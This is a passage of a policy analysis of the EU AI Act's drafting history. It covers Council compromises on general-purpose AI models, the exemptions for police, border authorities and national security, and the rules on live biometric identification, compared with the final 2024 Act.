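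The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, had already argued in May that general-purpose systems were not low-risk. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) says that one language system can be the foundation for several hundred applications, so a single flaw can spread to all of them. The institute cited a system in which researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias. It also thought that checking the original system once would save work for the many companies that built on it, and it wanted an outside body to do the checking.

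This is a good answer to the claim that a model carries no risk until someone applies it, but it is less convincing on cost. The software firm would still need its own assessment, because checking the original model cannot show whether a particular recruitment tool treats applicants fairly.

The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) argued that developers may have little idea how customers use their systems, which would make risk management "technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The French and Czech drafts gave grounds for this objection by requiring developers to read "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use, so a model's developer might have to consider exam marking, credit scoring and recruitment all at once. However, the text still included the French provision limiting risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably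 reduce.

The American paper that Euractiv obtained in October gives no opinion on the Czech plan for an implementing act, so Euractiv's contrast between the two positions is misleading. Although the paper dates from October, its comments on general-purpose AI respond to the first part of the September draft, which had left Articles 4a and 4b unchanged. The Americans urged the Czechs to reconsider these articles in the second part, which the Czechs had already done on 23 September.

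Euractiv also reported that Washington opposed making developers cooperate with their customers. The paper's request was more conditional. It called on the Council to delete Articles 4b(5) and 4c to the extent that they forced companies to disclose trade secrets, or else to clarify them. Article 4c exempted developers that ruled out high-risk uses and did not require any disclosure, so deleting it would have hurt the American companies the paper defended.

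Edwards had the opposite worry about trade secrets. She thought the protection for confidential information "could pretty much render this duty non-existent", because a developer could withhold whatever its customers needed. The adopted text did not settle the matter, but referred to the Act's general confidentiality rules and allowed the Commission to specify later what developers had to share.

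Mozilla wanted to divide the duties according to who could meet them. The developer would handle risk management and design as far as possible and undergo an assessment. The company adapting the model would test it in its actual setting and arrange human oversight. Mozilla accepted that an implementing act could fill in the details if the Act gave the Commission a clear mandate. It objected strongly to Article 4c, which let developers avoid responsibility by adding an exclusion to their instructions.

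The good-faith condition was meant to prevent that, but it is hard to see how it would have worked. Every developer of a language model knows that some customers will ignore the instructions. If that knowledge counted as a sufficient reason to expect misuse, no developer could have used the exception, and otherwise nearly all of them could have.

Mozilla partly agreed with the industry associations on open source. It feared that volunteers and researchers would stop publishing models if publication made them liable, and it proposed an exemption for non-commercial releases that gave other companies the information they needed. Its warning that publishers would face "all provider obligations" was too strong, since Article 4b imposed only some of them and exempted smaller firms, but it was unclear whether a volunteer project would count as a firm.

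### From general-purpose systems to models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. The ambassadors had already cleared the text by then, so ChatGPT did not influence the Council's rules. The definition of general-purpose AI was broad enough to cover ChatGPT, but the adopted text did not settle what OpenAI would have to do.

The Parliament had more time to react. In 2023, Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the Parliament's members had agreed on stricter duties for foundation models such as ChatGPT. During the final talks that December, a note from the Council of the EU instead set out duties for all general-purpose AI models, including documentation for companies that build on them and a summary of the training data. The presidency also proposed considering additional requirements for some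 models.

The 2024 Act follows this approach. Developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also, among other duties, assess risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

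Developers can no longer avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses, and there is no general exemption for smaller firms. Open-source models were treated more leniently than in the Council's text. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) exempted them from some duties if the developer published the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The Act kept a version of this exemption, but not for the most capable models.

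These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, 2025). According to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, lower than the €20 million or 4% that the Council chose in 2022. The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, but could not fine developers until 2 August 2026.

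Much of the supervision relies on a voluntary code of practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported in 2026 that Anthropic, which has signed the code, was in regular contact with the AI Office and had briefed the Commission on the cyber capabilities and risks of its Mythos model. That April, there was still a dispute over who should supervise a system whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Council of the EU listed the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities as an open topic in the talks on the Digital Omnibus.

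Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties. If the software firm built its recruitment tool on one of these models, the model's developer does not yet have to give the firm the documentation.

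## Exemptions for police, border authorities and national security

The AI Act covers public authorities as well as companies, so a police force or border agency that operates a high-risk system has duties as its user. Interior and justice ministers discussed the proposal at an informal meeting in July 2021, and their experts joined a workshop that September on what it would mean for policing. Over the following year, governments loosened the rules on testing, registration and oversight for police and border authorities, and excluded national security from the Act entirely.

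### The ban on live identification

The Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. This means identifying people at a distance and without significant delay by comparing their faces or other bodily characteristics with a database, as live facial recognition does in a street. The ban had three exceptions:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children
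- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or prosecuting perpetrators or suspects of the 32 types of offence in the EU's law on arrest warrants, if the national maximum sentence was at least three years

A government that wanted to use these exceptions first had to pass a national law. According to the chart *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021), a judge or an independent authority then had to approve each use, based on "objective evidence or clear indications" that it was necessary and proportionate. The ban did not cover searches of recorded footage, which Annex III listed as high-risk along with seven uses in policing and four in migration, asylum and border control.

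The Slovenian presidency widened the exceptions in November 2021. Statewatch published the new wording on the day the presidency circulated it. It also allowed police to use the systems against threats to health or critical infrastructure and to look for people already convicted of an offence, and it allowed others to operate the systems on their behalf.

The text that ministers adopted in December 2022 went further, dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent. The third exception now covered the 32 listed types of offence and any other specific offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years. It also allowed police to locate or identify "a natural person" for a criminal investigation, which on a literal reading includes a witness. Recital 19 no longer matched the article, because it still referred only to perpetrators or suspects of the listed offences.

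Two other changes narrowed the ban itself. The Commission had defined "real-time" to include short delays, so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Council's definition covered only instant or near-instant identification, and the warning about minor delays appeared only in a recital. Another recital excluded prisons and border control areas from publicly accessible spaces, so the ban would not apply at passport control.

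The governments were stricter than the Commission in one respect, the timing of authorisation in urgent cases. The Commission would have let police request it after they had finished using the system, but the Council's text required them to request it during use and stop at once if the authority refused.

### The French changes of April 2022

The French presidency reworked the policing provisions throughout the draft and presented them at the April session with justice and home affairs experts. According to the Council's May progress report, the presidency refined the biometric definitions to clarify which police uses fell under the ban, and it also added two exemptions.

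The first was for emergencies. A national authority could already authorise a high-risk system for exceptional reasons before its conformity assessment was complete. France's version let police start using such a system and ask for authorisation afterwards. In the December version, this required an urgent situation involving exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. If the authority refused, police had to stop using the system and discard all the results. The article on live identification had no such requirement to discard results, so police could have kept any match they had already found.

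The second exemption concerned emotion recognition software, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions. Users normally had to inform the people exposed to it. France waived this requirement for systems that the law allows in criminal investigations, as the Commission had already done for biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their bodily characteristics.

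Some governments wanted a separate law for police, migration, asylum and financial investigations, or at least a separate chapter. According to the French report, which gives no reasons, the "vast majority" preferred a single law for all sectors. Telecom ministers had already endorsed that approach in October 2021, and the exemptions probably made a separate law less urgent for interior ministries. Governments still disagreed about the content, with some asking for stricter limits on live identification and others wanting fewer bans and fewer police uses on the high-risk list.

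### Fingerprints and the word "remote"

By May 2022, the French progress report referred to "biometric identification systems" without the word "remote". Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*, relaying Euractiv's report on the fourth compromise, attributes the deletion to the Slovenian presidency, which had found the word confusing. Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition* reports that the June text gave biometric identification a "functional" definition, based on what a system does.

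Without the word "remote", the definition was too broad, because the ban could have applied to routine identity checks. For example, an officer might stop a man in the street who refuses to give his name, and have him press a finger on a portable scanner that compares the print with a police database and returns a name within seconds. This is immediate biometric identification by police in a public place.

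The Czech presidency restored "remote" and "at a distance" in October because of fingerprint systems, according to the Council of the EU's covering note. The presidency also specified that remote identification happens without the person's active involvement, which excludes cases where someone places a finger on a scanner. Biometric Update describes distance and the lack of involvement as two conditions, but the December definition says "typically at a distance", so only the lack of involvement was strictly required.

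### Biometric categorisation

Biometric Update also relayed Euractiv's report that the Czechs had removed biometric categorisation from the high-risk list in July. This changed little from the Commission's proposal, which, according to European Commission slides, named categorisation in the heading of the first area of Annex III but listed only remote identification as a use. The Council's December summary of deletions does not mention categorisation. Euractiv suggested the Czechs could use the removal as a bargaining chip with the Parliament, which could ask for categorisation to be restored.

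Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Act's treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022) pointed out a separate problem with the definition of categorisation. The definition depended on "biometric data", which the Commission had limited to data that can identify a particular person. Software that grouped people by skin colour, or inferred their gender from the smell of their sweat, might not use such data, so its provider could argue that the rules did not apply.

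A provider could have made much the same argument under the Council's final definition of biometric data. That definition dropped the condition about identifying a person, but recital 7 still called for an interpretation consistent with the GDPR, whose definition contains that condition.

### Police and border uses removed from Annex III

The Council's December summary lists three deletions from the high-risk list, all in policing or border control. The annex of the Council of the EU's adopted text confirms each of them:

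- **Crime analytics.** The Commission had listed software that searches large data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships between people. Slovenia removed this entry in 2021, and point 6(g) of the adopted annex reads "[deleted]".
- **Detection of deep fakes by police.** Slovenia narrowed this entry and the Czechs removed it in July. Point 6(c) is also marked as deleted.
- **Verification of travel documents.** The Commission had listed systems that check whether documents are authentic. This was point 7(c), which is deleted too.

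The removal of crime analytics from the high-risk list matters most, because such software can direct suspicion at particular people. The adopted text still treated profiling individuals during an investigation as high-risk, but a tool that found links between phone numbers without profiling anyone could fall outside that category. The other two kinds of system mainly examine files and documents, although a wrong result could still lead to an accusation of forgery.

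Five police uses and three border uses remained in Annex III, including lie detectors, assessments of a person's risk of offending, and the examination of asylum applications. Like the rest of the annex, they were subject to the "purely accessory" test.

### The Czech exemptions from oversight and disclosure

The Czech drafts changed the obligations of police and border authorities using systems that were still high-risk. In September, the presidency added protection for "sensitive operational data" to six articles, according to the Council of the EU's covering note. For example, a police force that discovered a serious incident had to inform the provider, but could withhold such data. The adopted text did not define "sensitive operational data".

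The same draft let developers test high-risk systems on the public before selling them, normally only with each person's informed consent. It waived consent for police tests if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome had a negative effect on the person. Other participants could withdraw at any time, but people who did not know about a test could hardly do so.

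In October, the presidency exempted high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, and tests of these systems, from the EU's database. It also widened an exception to the rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Police and immigration authorities could now skip this step if it was disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under the December text, a police force may use live facial recognition at a railway station to find a man wanted for armed robbery only if national law allows it and, normally, a judge approves the operation in advance. If the system matches a passing face to the man's photograph, a single officer can act on the match where national law has waived the second check. Neither the provider nor the police force has to register the system, so a traveller stopped by mistake cannot look it up in the database.

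### The national security exclusion

The Act would not apply at all if an intelligence service ran the same system at the same station to protect national security. The Commission had excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In November 2021, Slovenia added national security to the exclusion because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. The Council of the EU's progress report cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU for this rule, but the rule is in the Treaty on European Union, as the final text states.

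Governments broadly welcomed the exclusion, but some asked what "national security" meant. In July, the Czech presidency extended the exclusion to military, defence and national security activities "regardless of the type of entity" carrying them out. A private company analysing images for an intelligence service would therefore be exempt too.

In October, the presidency added the use of AI systems to the main exclusion. Biometric Update, following Euractiv, described this as an expansion and one of the most substantial changes in the draft. According to the covering note, the change was a matter of alignment, and the presidency deleted another paragraph, Article 2(3a), because the main exclusion now covered use. The September draft therefore seems to have excluded use already.

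Recital -12a explains how the exclusion applies to products with several purposes. A company that sells facial recognition to both police and intelligence services must comply with the Act, but the intelligence services may use the product without following the rules for users. If police take over a system built only for intelligence work, they must make sure it complies.

The governments' case rests on national competence and the special needs of security work. This case is stronger for military AI, which international law also regulates, than for domestic surveillance. In a 2020 case on the retention of phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. In its text, the Council also treated "public security" as police work, to which the Act applied, without explaining how it differed from national security.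 A counter-terrorism unit could plausibly describe the same operation as either.

### Arguments over secrecy and urgency

The governments justified the police exemptions by citing the need to allow flexibility and keep operational data confidential. Publishing the details of an investigation could help a suspect, but the exemption from registration covered even the name of a system and its provider, which would rarely reveal anything about a particular operation. Recital 38 of the Council's own text warned that police systems that were not sufficiently transparent and documented could hamper the right to a fair trial.

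If a police force developed its own high-risk system, the technical documentation would stay on police premises, but supervisors' inspectors could demand immediate access if they had security clearance. An inspection might uncover a faulty system, but it would not help a defendant who did not know that police had used one.

Urgency is a good reason to let police start before they have authorisation, especially if they must discard the results when an authority refuses it. It is a weaker reason to drop the second check on a match, because a colleague can usually compare two pictures quickly. The waiver was also not limited to emergencies, and Recital 48 acknowledged the "significant consequences for persons in case of incorrect matches".

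Civil society groups objected to remote identification more fundamentally. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), by the European network of digital rights groups EDRi, argues that biometric mass surveillance removes people's anonymity and interferes with their enjoyment of public spaces. The Council accepted much of this in recital 18, including that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling.

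The disagreement was about whether narrow exceptions could limit the harm of scanning. Judges can restrict an operation to one suspect, one station and one afternoon, which is far less intrusive than permanent scanning. But the system still has to scan everyone who passes, and the Council's five-year rule made the exceptions harder to describe as narrow.

### The exemptions in the 2024 Act

Live identification was among the hardest issues in the final talks with the Parliament in December 2023. Some members wanted a complete ban, but Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports that the negotiators let police use it under certain conditions. The negotiators also kept most of the Council's other exemptions, adding safeguards to some.

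| Subject | Council's text, December 2022 | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Excluded, whoever carries out the activity | Kept for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Urgent use of an unassessed system | Police may request authorisation during or after use | Kept |
| Second check of a biometric match | Not required where the law considers it disproportionate | Kept |
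| Emotion recognition | No duty to inform people in lawful criminal investigations | Kept |
| Sensitive operational data | Protected but not defined | Kept, with a definition |
| Consent to police tests | Not required if asking would prevent the test | Kept, but personal data must be deleted after the test |
| Registration of police and border systems | Not required | Required, in a non-public part of the database |

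The Act also keeps the three deletions from Annex III. It does not list crime analytics or deep-fake detection, and it expressly excludes verifying travel documents from a new entry on identifying people in migration and border control.

The Parliament achieved more on live identification. The Act again requires threats to life to be "imminent", drops threats to health and critical infrastructure, and again treats identification after a short delay as real-time. Police can look only for suspects, and only for 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They could still use it to look for the man wanted for armed robbery. The police force would first have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, although in an urgent case it could register later. If a judge refused an urgent request, the force would have to delete the results.

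Legal experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* called the ban on live identification only an "in-principle prohibition", with complex conditions and exceptions. How much it restricts police depends partly on each country, since a government can choose not to allow live identification at all.

Biometric categorisation returned to the high-risk list, as the European Commission's *Biometrics* page shows. The entry covers systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. The list also includes emotion recognition. The Act bans some categorisation outright, such as inferring a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, a practice the Council had treated as high-risk.

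The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The postponement of the high-risk requirements to December 2027 also covers biometrics, policing and border control, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. Until then, the Act does not require a second person to confirm a match, even in countries that have not waived the check.
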